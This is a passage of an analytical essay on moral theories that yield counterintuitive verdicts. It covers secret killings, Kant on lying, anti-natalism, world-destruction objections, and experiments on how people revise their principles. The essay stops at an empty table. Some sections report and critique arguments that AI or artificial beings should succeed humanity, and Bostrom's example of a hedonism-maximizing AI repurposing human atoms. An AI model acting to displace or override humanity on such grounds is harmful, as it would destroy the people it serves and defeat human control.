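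In *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer built on Henry Sidgwick to argue that some acts are right only if kept secret. In their version of the surgeon's case, a surgeon is about to perform a delicate brain operation on a patient whose organs could save four others. She could let the patient die on the table without anyone suspecting. They accept that killing the patient could be right if the secret were safe, though it would be wrong to do it openly or to recommend it to other surgeons. They also think the public should keep condemning such killings, to protect trust in surgeons.

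De Lazari-Radek and Singer keep the intuition as a rule for society to teach and enforce. They can also explain it away as a judgment about the surgeon, since people who have learned a good rule will feel inclined to follow it even in the rare case where breaking it would do more good. Hare could say much the same, but de Lazari-Radek and Singer are more willing to say that a particular person should break the rule and tell nobody.

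Critics object that we should be able to defend a moral principle in public. Williams called utilitarian views that fail this test "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because a small elite would follow one morality and teach another to everyone else. Publishing the article also slightly weakens the trust that, by its own argument, we should protect, because a patient who reads it has some reason to worry about surgeons who agree with it. Sidgwick saw this problem and concluded that utilitarians should keep the doctrine of secret acts fairly secret too.

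### How many philosophers would push

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked professional philosophers about two cases with the same numbers as the surgeon's. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, someone can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. PhilPeople, the website that publishes the results, gives these shares of the roughly 1,740 philosophers who answered each question:

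| Case | Should do it | Should not do it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 63% | 13% |
| Footbridge | 22% | 56% |

Most of the others were undecided, found the question too unclear, or thought it had no correct answer. About 1,060 of those who would divert the trolley also gave a footbridge answer that can be compared, and only 370, or 35 percent, would push the man. Almost nobody would push him but leave the switch alone. The psychologist Joshua Greene attributes the difference mainly to an automatic emotional reaction against harming someone with our own hands.

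The view most closely associated with pushing in the survey appears, from its totals, to be consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes and includes all forms of utilitarianism. Of the 482 respondents who held this view, 230 (48 percent) would push, compared with 14 percent of the 845 who did not hold it. If the view is consequentialism, consequentialists are more than three times as likely as other philosophers to accept the counterintuitive verdict, but about half of them do not endorse it.

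The half who don't push have not necessarily put an intuition above their theory. Some may be rule consequentialists. Others may count violating someone's rights as part of what makes an outcome bad, or be unable to believe that one man's body would stop a trolley. The survey didn't collect reasons, and fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited took part.

Philosophers have moved slightly away from the utilitarian answer in the switch case. Between 2009 and 2020, the share in comparable departments who would not divert the trolley rose from 7.6 to 11.9 percent, according to PhilPeople. Part of this rise may be because fewer philosophers said they were unfamiliar with the case, with that share falling from 4.5 percent to less than 1 percent.

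Both sides of this dispute usually agree that five deaths are worse than one, but disagree about what we may do to prevent them. John Taurek denied even that five deaths are worse in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), another of Herok's case studies. Taurek imagined a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He said he would toss a coin, which gives everyone an equal chance. He argued that losses to different people do not add up to a larger loss that anyone suffers, since each person would lose only one life. On average the coin toss saves three people, whereas giving the drug to the five always saves five. Frances Kamm and others replied that if one person on each side makes a tie, a second person on one side must be able to break it, or her life would make no difference to what we should do. Few philosophers have accepted Taurek's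 coin toss. Jens Timmermann kept the concern for individuals but proposed a lottery in which each of the six has one ticket. If any of the five wins, all five get the drug, so they have a five in six chance of being saved.

### Kant and the murderer at the door

In 1797 the political writer Benjamin Constant argued that society would be impossible if everyone had to tell the truth without exception. He mentioned a German philosopher who held that if a murderer chasing our friend asks whether the friend is hiding in our house, it would be a crime to lie to him. Constant proposed that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others.

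Kant replied the same year in *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*. He said that he remembered making the claim somewhere, though he couldn't recall where, and he defended it. He assumed that you cannot avoid answering yes or no, and argued roughly as follows:

1. Contracts, and all rights that depend on them, require people to be able to rely on what others declare.
2. A lie helps to undermine that reliance. Even if it does not wrong the murderer, who is forcing you to answer, it wrongs humanity in general.
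3. A duty that all contracts depend on must hold without exception, because allowing exceptions would make it uncertain and useless.
4. So you must answer truthfully, however much harm this may do to you or anyone else.

Kant added an argument about responsibility. Suppose you tell the murderer that your friend is out, not knowing that your friend has slipped away. If the murderer leaves, meets him in the street and kills him, Kant thinks you can justly be held responsible for the death. If you had told the truth as you knew it, neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house. But if you tell the truth and your friend dies, Kant thinks you are not to blame, because you only did your duty.

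This last argument is weak. Kant holds the liar responsible for bad luck but excuses the truthful person from a death that anyone could have predicted. The second step is also doubtful if it concerns actual effects, since lies to murderers hardly make people less willing to trust a written contract. Kant probably meant the stricter claim that a liar acts on a principle that would destroy trust if it were a law for everyone. But "Tell the truth, except to murderers looking for their victims" could also be a law for everyone, and Kant does not show that contracts could not survive it.

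Kant's verdict is in one way harder to accept than Smart's. Smart would commit a terrible wrong to save hundreds of lives, while Kant would let a friend die to avoid a lie that most people would consider admirable. Kant also expresses none of Smart's discomfort. He does not try to debunk the contrary intuition or claim that other theories fare worse. He thought that reason establishes the duty not to lie independently of our reactions to cases, so he had little need to explain those reactions.

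Kant had not always been so strict. Years earlier, in lectures that his students wrote down, he allowed an untruth to a robber who has seized you by the throat and demands to know where you keep your money. Like the murderer at the door, the robber forces you to speak and means to misuse your answer.

### What later Kantians did with the verdict

Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who built his own system on Kant's, accepted Kant's ban on lying in *The System of Ethics* (1798). But he argued that you should tell the pursuer you will not answer, and then defend your friend, if necessary with your life. This keeps the duty not to lie and much of the ordinary judgment that you must protect your friend, but it evades Kant's condition that you have to say yes or no.

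Christine Korsgaard offered the best-known softer reading in *The Right to Lie* (1986), which applies two of Kant's formulations of his basic principle to the case. Under the formula of universal law, you may act on a principle only if you could will everyone to act on it. Korsgaard argues that this permits the lie. A murderer usually hides his purpose and assumes that you do not know it, so he would believe your answer even if everyone lied to murderers. The argument is less convincing if he announces his purpose, since he would then expect a lie.

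The formula of humanity forbids treating a person merely as a means. Korsgaard thinks this rules out lying to the murderer, because the lie manipulates his beliefs without giving him a chance to agree. The formula of universal law, however, permits the lie. She resolves the conflict by treating the formula of humanity as an ideal for how people should live together, and the formula of universal law as a minimum that holds even when others are evil. A person who faces a murderer may fall back on the minimum. Hare's theory also has two levels, but his higher level supports the counterintuitive verdict in the sheriff's case, while Korsgaard uses her distinction to avoid the counterintuitive verdict that lying to the murderer is wrong.

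Other Kantians, such as Allen Wood and Helga Varden, read the essay mainly as a work on law. Kant says he is discussing a duty of right, the kind that a state may enforce, and sets aside what a liar owes to himself. Wood takes this duty to cover only solemn declarations that others are entitled to rely on, such as testimony in court. Forbidding a witness to lie under oath, even to protect a friend, is much easier to accept than forbidding a householder to mislead a killer. An earlier defender of Kant, H. J. Paton, treated the essay as a lapse by an ageing man and argued that it did not follow from the rest of Kant's theory.

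Hardly any prominent Kantian now holds that you should tell the murderer where your friend is. The PhilPapers Survey had no question about this case, so there is no figure to compare with the 48 percent of consequentialists who would push. Still, the difference between the two groups seems large, and the structure of their theories may help to explain it. Someone whose only basic principle is the utilitarian one cannot reject McCloskey's verdict without changing that principle. Kant stated his basic principle in several ways and never showed convincingly that it forbids every lie, so a Kantian can drop the absolute ban on lying and keep nearly everything else. Smart and Kant both accepted the verdicts their critics put to them, but most of their followers looked for versions of the theories that avoid those verdicts.

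## Theories that favour an end to humanity or its replacement

Smart's sheriff kills one man to save hundreds of others, but some theories imply that it would be better if no humans were left, or if happier beings replaced us. Almost everyone thinks that people now alive should be able to live out their lives, and most also think that humanity should continue after them. A philosopher can give up the second belief and still hold that nobody may kill existing people.

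### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar, a South African philosopher, argued in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence always harms the person who comes into existence. He concludes that people should stop having children, a position that philosophers call anti-natalism. His main argument compares a person's life with a world in which that person never exists:

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
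|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

The judgments in the right-hand column are comparative. The absence of pain is good because it is better than the pain the person would have felt. The absence of pleasure is "not bad" because it is no worse than the pleasure would have been, since nobody exists to miss it. The conclusion follows quickly:

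1. As far as pain is concerned, never existing is better than existing.
2. As far as pleasure is concerned, existing is not better than never existing.
3. So never existing has an advantage over existing, and existing has none over never existing.
4. So coming into existence is always a harm.

The amounts of pleasure and pain make no difference to this result. The philosopher David Boonin imagined a lucky child whose life would contain a million units of pleasure and 100 units of pain. Most people would subtract the pain from the pleasure and call the life excellent. Benatar counts the pain against creating the child but gives the pleasure no weight in favour, so he thinks even this child would be better off never existing.

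Benatar illustrates the point with two people, Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy never falls ill but would recover slowly. Quick recovery is good for Sick, yet it gives Sick no advantage over Healthy, who never needs it. Skott Brill objects that quick recovery is only a means to an end, whereas pleasure is good in itself. Benatar answers that both are goods whose absence deprives nobody. Healthy is not deprived by lacking quick recovery, but much of the disagreement between Benatar and his critics is about whether pleasure is similar in this way.

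Benatar (2012), in *Every Conceivable Harm*, calls the asymmetry a fundamental moral truth, and he suspects that people accept it until they see where it leads. He also defends it as the best explanation of four common judgments:

- We have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy.
- It is strange to have a child for that child's own benefit, but not strange to avoid having one because the child would suffer.
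- Parents can regret, for a child's sake, having created someone who suffers, but nobody can regret for a child's sake that a happy child never existed.
- We are rightly sad about people who suffer far away, but not about the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

Herok, who uses Benatar as another case study, argues that ethicists never treat an intuition as evidence that its content is true, though they may use it to clarify or persuade. Benatar's list of judgments that the asymmetry explains seems to conflict with this claim, because he asks readers to keep the asymmetry on the grounds that they already accept those judgments.

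Benatar has one principle that fits four judgments but conflicts with a fifth, that a very happy life does not harm the person who lives it. His critics keep the fifth and look for other ways to explain the four. Elizabeth Harman suggests that our reasons not to cause suffering are stronger than our reasons to cause good experiences. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, replies that this does not explain why we have a much stronger reason to give an existing person decades of further happiness than to create someone who would enjoy decades of happiness, whereas Benatar can explain it. Draper insists that critics must account for all four judgments, and says that even then a single explanation would be preferable to several. But a reader who is sure enough of the fifth judgment can reasonably accept several explanations.

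Draper accepts every cell of Benatar's table but rejects his conclusion. For Draper, pain is bad unconditionally, while a person's pleasure has value only if that person exists at some time. Suppose Jane would have a very happy life. By the standards that apply if she exists, existing is much better for her. By the standards that apply if she never exists, her pleasure has no value and never existing is better. Benatar in effect uses only the standards that apply either way. Draper treats both sets of standards as equal and concludes that neither outcome is better for Jane, but that they aren't equally good either. One reason Draper gives for choosing this principle for ranking outcomes over Benatar's is that it preserves a common-sense judgment Benatar gives up, that people with very good lives would not be better off never having existed.

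Benatar's second argument concerns the quality of human lives. He cites psychological evidence that people remember good experiences more readily than bad ones, adapt to misfortune, and judge their lives by comparison with other people's, so they overlook harms everyone suffers. He infers that most people's lives are much worse than they believe. Even if he is wrong about that, parents expose each child to a risk of terrible suffering, which he compares to Russian roulette with the gun pointed at the child. Saul Smilansky replied that people report being happier in countries where we would expect them to be, which suggests that their reports are fairly reliable. Benatar points out that the same pattern would appear if people everywhere overestimated their happiness by a similar amount. That answers Smilansky, but it shows only that lives may be worse than people say, and a life that someone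 rates at 80 when it is really worth 60 is still a good one.

Smart disliked his verdict about the sheriff, but Benatar says that he and other anti-natalists do not find their view "in the least bit counter-intuitive". He says people resist it because having children comes naturally and brings families so much joy. He calls the contrary intuitions unreflective and attributes them to well-documented biases. Yet he rejects Christopher Belshaw's argument for anti-natalism, partly because its premise that killing a baby never wrongs it is so controversial.

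### Starting a life and continuing one

Benatar thinks it would be better if humanity became extinct, provided this happened because people stopped having children. He does not think anyone should kill existing people. He distinguishes a life worth starting from a life worth continuing, and says people confuse the two when they use the ordinary phrase "a life worth living". People who exist usually have a strong interest in continuing to live, but someone who does not exist has no interest in coming into existence. In his example, lacking a limb makes a life not worth starting, but is nowhere near enough to make it worth ending.

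Rafe McGregor and Ema Sullivan-Bissett argued that this distinction fails. When a person dies, the absence of her pain is good, and the absence of her pleasure seems not to be bad, because she is no longer there to miss it. If so, suicide would almost always be preferable to living. Benatar replies that death does deprive someone, namely the person who was alive and would have enjoyed those pleasures. Followers of the ancient philosopher Epicurus deny that death harms the person who dies. Benatar says that if they are right, killing does not harm its victims, and everyone has to accept this whether or not they accept his asymmetry.

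His reply works for most individuals. Suppose an adult has 60 units of pleasure and 40 units of pain ahead of her. Before she existed, the pleasure was no reason to create her and the pain was a reason not to. Now that she exists, losing the pleasure would be a deprivation, so the same table gives a balance of 20 units in favour of her continuing to live.

The reply is weaker if Benatar is also right about how bad our lives are. If the woman has only 30 units of pleasure ahead and 40 of pain, the balance favours death unless continued life matters to her for some further reason. Benatar thinks it can. He says that a life with serious suffering may still be worth continuing, depending on how much harm we think death does, and that the worst parts may lie in the past or the distant future. He also accepts that suicide is justified more often than most people believe. The worse he takes life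 to be, the more his position depends on the badness of death and the less on the asymmetry.

The distinction also does little to protect existing people when harm is added up across everyone, including future people. Suppose that killing all eight billion people now alive would do each of them 20 units of harm, or 160 billion in total. If they live, they and their descendants will have 100 billion children, each with 40 units of pain. On Benatar's table the children's pleasures do not count in favour of creating them, so their births would do 4 trillion units of harm. Someone who wanted only to minimise harm would kill everyone. Benatar could reply, as he does to the Epicureans, that this verdict comes from adding another view to his. Draper agrees that Benatar is not committed to killing off the species. But ruling it out takes a separate objection to killing people, which the asymmetry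 does not supply.

### The ruler with the painless weapon

According to strong negative utilitarianism, an act is right if it leaves no more suffering than any alternative would. Happiness matters only as a way to reduce suffering. The idea is often traced to Karl Popper, who proposed that we should seek the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness.

R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, replied with the case of a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Some people are certain to suffer if humanity survives, and using the weapon would prevent all future human suffering, so the theory seems to make it the ruler's duty to use it. R. N. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, who wrote about the sheriff, argued in a later chapter also called *Negative utilitarianism* (1989) that it would be uncharitable to read Popper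 as holding this theory.

The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised the same difficulty against his own theory, on which no amount of good can make up for certain evils, three years before R. N. Smart. In a later version, the world has become a paradise in which people very occasionally suffer something mild and brief. Negative utilitarianism still implies that someone who could painlessly kill everyone should do so, and that verdict is even harder to accept in this case.

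Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, observes that many philosophers who use this objection prefer some other form of utilitarianism, and argues that they face an objection at least as serious. Total utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone and replace them with beings who would have more well-being in total. This implication extends to all of humanity the replaceability that Singer discussed for a single infant. Dale Jamieson described the replacement objection in 1984, but Knutsson finds that philosophers have barely mentioned it since, while continuing to cite the ruler's weapon.

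The two theories differ over which catastrophe they favour. The figures below are illustrative and cover everything that happens from now on:

| Outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Total utilitarian score | Negative utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity continues | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | −400 |
| Everyone dies and nothing follows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone dies and happier beings follow | 2,000 | 900 | 1,100 | −900 |

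A negative utilitarian ranks the empty world first and replacement last, a total utilitarian does the reverse, and neither ranks the continuation of humanity first. J. J. C. Smart wrote that a classical utilitarian could favour blowing up the world only if he were a pessimist who thought that sentient beings are mostly miserable. The table shows why Knutsson disagrees. In the table, humanity's balance of happiness over suffering is well above zero, yet total utilitarianism still favours killing everyone to make room for something better.

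### How utilitarians answer

Defenders of either theory can say the killing would be less terrible than it sounds, but Knutsson thinks negative utilitarians can say this more convincingly. We already accept some killing that prevents harm, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker, but we do not accept killing people to make room for happier ones. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the injured animal benefits from its death and the attacker threatens others, whereas most of the ruler's victims want to live and threaten nobody.

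Knutsson adds that the world contains so much suffering that destroying it might not be much of a loss. His evidence includes two experts' ratings of the lives of American farm animals, on a scale from −10 to 10. The experts gave caged laying hens −8 and −7 but chickens raised for meat 3 and −8, which shows how uncertain such ratings are. He also denies that positive well-being exists. When he examines his own experience, even at moments of great accomplishment, he finds mainly relief from something bad. If he is right, destroying a paradise would destroy nothing of positive value. He grants that people who describe their experiences differently may disagree with him in a way that argument can't settle.

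A more practical reply is that killing everyone would almost never have the best results. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering with no one to help them, and if all life on Earth died, beings that suffer might evolve again. A utilitarian of either kind also has good reason to cooperate with people who hold other values, since she will achieve more of what she wants that way. These are strong reasons against any actual attempt, but they do not change what the theories would imply if the facts were different, just as the likelihood that the surgeon would be caught does not settle the case in which secrecy is certain.

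Hare's defence is that people should cultivate dispositions that would stop them from ever considering such an act. This has the same limitation, and Knutsson rejects it for both theories. The act could still be right by the theory's own standard, and a utilitarian might want at least one powerful person, such as a president, to be prepared to do it if enough well-being were at stake.

He concludes only that the ruler's weapon is no reason to prefer total to negative utilitarianism. That is a good answer to total utilitarian critics, but not to critics who think both theories are wrong and can now cite one more case against each.

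Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, instead replaces negative utilitarianism's hedonistic account of value with one based on needs, so that the theory no longer requires us to end all sentient life. A defence of related views from the Center for Reducing Suffering separates three questions that the story of the ruler combines: whether a world without sentient beings would be perfect, whether pressing a button that ended the world would always produce the best outcome, and whether it would be right to pursue an empty world in practice, even by coercion. Someone can think an empty world would be perfect and still think it wrong to pursue one by coercion, but a strict consequentialist needs facts about the likely results to justify holding both views.

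### Shiller's argument for artificial successors

A utilitarian need not imagine killing anyone to favour replacement. Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should make way for artificial beings, and does so without assuming the total view. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
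2. We will be able to build them without our worst traits, such as cruelty, unfulfillable desires and bodies that decay with age.
3. If we can make life much better for the people or other beings who come after us, and the cost to us is fairly low, we should, even when our choice changes who will exist.
4. Artificial beings could live much better lives than humans and make more efficient use of the same resources.
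5. So once we can create such beings, we should bring about the extinction of the human race and devote our resources to them.

Shiller does not defend the claim about consciousness at length, and says it would be very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know we had succeeded. He defends the third step more fully. Most people agree that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves slightly by ruining the climate for our descendants, even though a different policy would have led to different descendants. We therefore cannot explain the wrong by saying that we made particular people worse off, and have to say that we chose a worse future over a better one. Shiller thinks that anyone who accepts this will find it hard to explain why we should avoid worse futures but have no reason to choose much better ones.

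What he endorses is milder than the word "extinction" suggests. He says that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do as a species, and that it could happen over generations as people had fewer children or none. The last humans would have their artificial successors for company. He does not endorse:

- forcing the change on existing people against their wishes
- suicide
- preventing anyone from having children
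- the claim that we have an obligation to replace ourselves, or would do wrong if we did not, which he neither affirms nor denies.

He allows that we might keep a "token number" of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity. In a footnote he adds that it is about as plausible that we should end all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial beings, because wild animals suffer so much.

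Shiller expects people to resist the conclusion, and he attributes this to a bias in favour of their own species, comparable to racism and sexism. He also admits that a reader could take the argument as a reductio and reject one of its assumptions. The weakest point may be the third step, which requires that existing people lose little by the change. Many people care deeply that there should be human beings after them, and for some of them the end of humanity would make much of their life's work pointless. If that counts as a loss to existing people, they might lose more than the third step allows. Shiller can discount this loss only by showing that the attachment is a prejudice. Comparing it to racism does not show this, because someone can want humanity to continue without thinking that other beings' interests matter less.

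Replacement also has defenders outside philosophy. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that digital intelligence or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. His reasons were that no single authority governs the world, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings tend to gain power over time. He encouraged people to view this succession positively, much as parents view their children's success. But even if succession is inevitable, it may not be desirable. None of his four reasons concerns whether the successors would be happy, or even conscious, so Shiller's argument would not support every future that Sutton predicts.

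Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, responded to such views with a debunking argument in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He argues that the thought of AI destroying humanity is painful, especially for the people building it. Believing that replacement would be good, or that nobody could prevent it, relieves the discomfort, so we should expect the belief to spread whether or not it is true. This plausibly explains the view's appeal, but like Huemer's account of why people reject the repugnant conclusion, it gives a reason for distrust without answering the arguments for the view.

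### Bostrom's preserve

In a *Science AMA series* discussion, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI with hedonism as its final goal, which would aim to fill the universe with "hedonium", matter organised to generate pleasure as efficiently as possible. Human brains are not the most efficient way to do this, so the AI would probably use our atoms for something else.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom was reluctant to accept that sacrifice, even for the sake of a greater good. He proposed a compromise in which hedonium takes up "everything except a small preserve, say the Milky Way", which humans keep for their own needs. He pointed out that this would achieve nearly all of that good, while humans would give up far less.

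Suppose there are 100 billion galaxies within reach, and that each yields 100 units of well-being as hedonium but only 1 unit as a home for humans. Converting them all to hedonium would yield 10 trillion units. Leaving one for humans would reduce that total by 99 units, or about one part in 100 billion. Most people would think this a trivial loss to accept for the survival of humanity.

A strict maximizer still rejects the compromise, because it compares totals and not fractions. The missing 99 units matter as much as they would if they were all the well-being in the universe, and each unit may stand for more happiness than humans have ever had. Shrinking the preserve to the Earth would reduce the loss, but the maximizer would still prefer to convert the Earth unless doing so destroyed more well-being than it created. The compromise appeals to people who reject the total view, either because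 they care about the survival of humans as well as the total or because they think additional happiness matters less once there is a vast amount of it.

### Who accepts and who draws back

Anti-natalism has a small following among philosophers. A conference on Benatar's work in Johannesburg led to a special journal issue in which three papers defended anti-natalism with arguments other than his asymmetry argument. Another contributor, Rivka Weinberg, thought his conclusion was probably right but had not found an argument that supported it. People who attend a conference on anti-natalism are likely to be more sympathetic to it than most, so these papers are weak evidence of views in the profession as a whole. Benatar reported in 2012 that none of the criticisms he was answering had led him to revise his views.

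Strong negative utilitarians are harder to count. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* lists philosophers with negative utilitarian or related views, but several hold modified versions. John Watkins called himself only "sort of" a negative utilitarian, and Clark Wolf confined his principle to social and population choices. Knutsson goes further than most by arguing that killing everyone could be the lesser evil, though he also gives many reasons to think it would not be the best choice in practice.

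Tännsjö, who accepted even the very repugnant conclusion, favours replacement most enthusiastically. In a Swedish text that Knutsson translates, he says that if we could create wiser and happier successors, we should step aside for them, and he pictures a night sky in which every point of light is "a blissful robot". But Knutsson knows of nowhere that Tännsjö recommends killing people, and suggests he may mean a gradual and peaceful change. Benatar's and Shiller's proposals also spare existing people, and Bostrom would reserve a galaxy for them.

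For Benatar and Shiller, this restraint follows from their views on the interests of existing people. A total utilitarian needs a different reason. Suppose that killing everyone would deprive eight billion people of forty good years each, or 320 billion years in total, but would let 100 billion equally happy successors begin their lives ten years sooner. That would add a trillion years. If nothing else changed, the total view would favour the killing, and Tännsjö could prefer the peaceful route only by showing that violence would have other bad effects.

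## Experiments on whether people give up the principle or the judgment

Most of the philosophers discussed so far defended a theory in print, and some are well known for accepting verdicts that others refused, so they are a poor guide to what most people do when a principle conflicts with a judgment about a case. Experimenters can create such a conflict for people who have no theory to defend, and record which belief they change. According to Gaitán, Aguiar and Viciana (2024), in *The Experimental Turn in Moral and Political Philosophy*, researchers have only recently begun to study reflective equilibrium in the laboratory.

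### Choosing between a principle and a case

Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022), in *Concrete Over Abstract*, tested 543 people recruited through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in studies. An earlier record of the study, *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour* (Schönegger and Grodeck, 2022), lists 600 participants. Participants could endorse any of several principles of population ethics, including two versions of utilitarianism and a person-affecting principle. They also judged specific cases that might conflict with those principles.

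Someone might, for example, endorse the total view and then prefer a world of ten people at welfare 100 to a world of 2,000 people at welfare 1. The total view favours the second world, by 2,000 to 1,000. When participants contradicted themselves in this way, they had three options:

- revoke the principle
- revise the judgment about the case
- continue without resolving the conflict.

Participants were significantly more likely to give up a principle than to change their judgment about a case, although some preferred to stay consistent with the principle. Fewer people endorsed each of the two versions of utilitarianism if they had judged the cases first. The order of the tasks made no significant difference to endorsement of the other principles.

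These participants treated the cases much as Parfit treated the repugnant conclusion in 1984, as a reason to reject the principle that implied it. But they had much less reason than a philosopher to keep the principle. When weighing a judgment against the extra principles needed to keep it, someone who has no use for a general theory gives almost no weight to each extra principle, so she will keep almost any judgment. The participants had also endorsed the principles only minutes earlier, without first working through an argument such as Huemer's benign addition.

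### How one case lowers agreement with a principle

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, used the case of the surgeon who could kill one patient to save five. They recruited 195 people online, with an average age of about 35, and had each person judge six short stories, three of them moral. The last story was the surgeon's case for one group and a story unrelated to morality for a control group.

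Both groups then rated their agreement with six statements. The target statement was that, when lives are at stake, people should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". The other five were there to hide the purpose of the study. Participants answered by moving a slider without numbers or marks, so that they could not easily remember and repeat an answer later. About six hours later, 67 of them returned, judged some unrelated stories and rated the target statement again.

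People who had read the surgeon's case agreed with the principle less than the control group did, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after six hours. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 79 percent of the control group agreed with the principle more than the average person who had read the case did at first, and about 72 percent did six hours later. The apparent decrease in the difference was not statistically reliable. An earlier experiment by Horne, Powell and another colleague found a larger difference, 1.10 standard deviations, immediately after people read the footbridge case.

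Horne and colleagues had expected a dilemma to change people's minds where other evidence often fails to. People who read evidence against their view of the death penalty tend to reject it or interpret it in their own favour, but a dilemma puts two of a person's own beliefs in conflict. The delay helps rule out two other explanations: that the story merely upset people for a few minutes, or that they adjusted their answers to look consistent.

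Two-thirds of the participants did not return, although their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who did. Six hours is also a short time over which to measure a change in moral belief. Because participants judged the case before they rated the principle, they had no opportunity to revise their judgment of the surgeon case in light of the principle. The experiment therefore shows that a case can weaken people's belief in a principle, but not that they give up principles more easily than case judgments. Schoenegger and Grodeck's study is better evidence for that, because it let people change either one.

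### What people mean when they endorse a principle

The participants in both studies may never have fully believed the principles they gave up. People often agree that "all ducks lay eggs", although male ducks do not. Lerner (2013) uses this tendency to argue against generalism, the view that we should by default trust our principles over our judgments about particular cases. If people agree with "always save the most lives" as loosely as they agree with the claim about ducks, the surgeon's case makes them notice an exception they would have accepted all along, so they change little of what they believe when they drop the principle.

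The same argument has less force against Smart or Kagan, who stated their principles carefully and knew the counterexamples. Someone who has considered the surgeon case and still says "always" means it literally, not as a loose generalization.

People may also judge a rule differently from the acts it covers. Caviola (2020) studied choices such as a hospital board's decision about which of two patients to help. People can support a choice in one case and still oppose a general rule that would require it, perhaps because they worry about the rule's other consequences or prefer not to make hard trade-offs until they have to. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reasoned similarly when they approved of a secret killing by a surgeon but not of a public rule allowing it. So when a participant's rule appears to conflict with her judgment in an experiment, she may be able to defend both.

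### Reflection about populations

Tännsjö doubted that most people share Parfit's intuition about the repugnant conclusion. In a 2015 experiment by Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom, the vast majority of participants preferred one person at the top of a five-point happiness scale to fifteen people at the bottom. This may not show that they share the intuition, because the scale described the bottom as "very sad", and participants may have thought that those fifteen lives were not worth living. If so, their preference would also follow from the total view.

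That criticism comes from *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which reports nine experiments with a total of 5,776 people. Participants preferred populations with higher total welfare and those with higher average welfare. Some of the resulting judgments were very odd, such as that adding suffering people to an already miserable world makes it better, as long as the newcomers raise the average. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of −80 and we add one more at −70. The only change is that another person suffers, yet the average rises from −80 to about −79, while total welfare falls from −800 to −870.

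Caviola and colleagues found that prompting people to reflect strengthened their preference for the population with the better total. Huemer and Tännsjö might welcome this result, since both think careful thought favours the total view. But in the miserable world, most philosophers find the total view's verdict obvious, and the average view has the repugnant implication. A person who shifts towards totals there is correcting a mistake rather than biting a bullet, and she might still refuse to trade ten billion excellent lives for any number of drab ones.

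The experiments also bear on Benatar's asymmetry. Participants thought that a population needed more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall, so they gave suffering extra weight. But they also thought it good to create a new happy person, whereas Benatar holds that the happiness a person would have does not count in favour of creating them.

Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, found much the same when he asked about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75 percent of respondents thought a child's future happiness and suffering were both morally relevant to the decision, while only 15 percent thought just the suffering was. Respondents who scored higher on cognitive reflection, roughly the habit of checking one's first answer, were more likely to consider the happiness relevant.

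Benatar defends his asymmetry partly because it explains judgments he takes to be common. The answers of Spears's respondents cast some doubt on how common those judgments are. The doubt is limited because a person can think a child's happiness is relevant and still deny that anyone has a duty to create the child. Reflective people may also differ from others in education or temperament, so the link with cognitive reflection does not show that thinking harder would change anyone's view.

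In both this research and older experiments on justice, people tend to combine values instead of choosing one. Gaitán and colleagues describe experiments from the 1980s that tested Rawls's claim that people choosing principles of justice impartially would give priority to the worst off. Participants overwhelmingly preferred a mixed rule that maximized average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. A systematizer who valued only the average would drop the guaranteed minimum, but most of these participants accepted a slightly more complicated rule to keep both.

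The Unjournal commissioned two expert evaluations of the paper by Caviola and colleagues. Reinstein, writing for The Unjournal, called the paper a strong start that needs follow-up. The anonymous second evaluator raised concerns that could make any study of this kind less meaningful, though Reinstein suspects further work could address some of them.

### A semester of moral philosophy

Laboratory studies usually give people only minutes to think. One much-discussed experiment tried to make participants more reflective by first giving them a three-question test. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, cite a 2022 replication of that experiment as part of the evidence that intuition, not deliberation, drives moral judgment. They suspected that such studies had not tested deliberation fairly, so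 they studied a semester-long introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton.

They surveyed 137 students who took the course and 62 who did not, at the start and end of the semester. The students used a seven-point scale to rate how right or wrong various actions are, including eating meat, abortion, euthanasia, and buying luxuries instead of giving to charity. For each rating, they also reported how confident they were, how much they relied on intuition or emotion, and how much they relied on deliberation or analysis. The readings for the course included Singer's essay on famine and Marquis's on abortion.

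The analysis covered the twelve issues discussed in the course. The table shows how much more the course students changed than the comparison group, in points on the seven-point scales.

| What the students reported | Difference between the groups |
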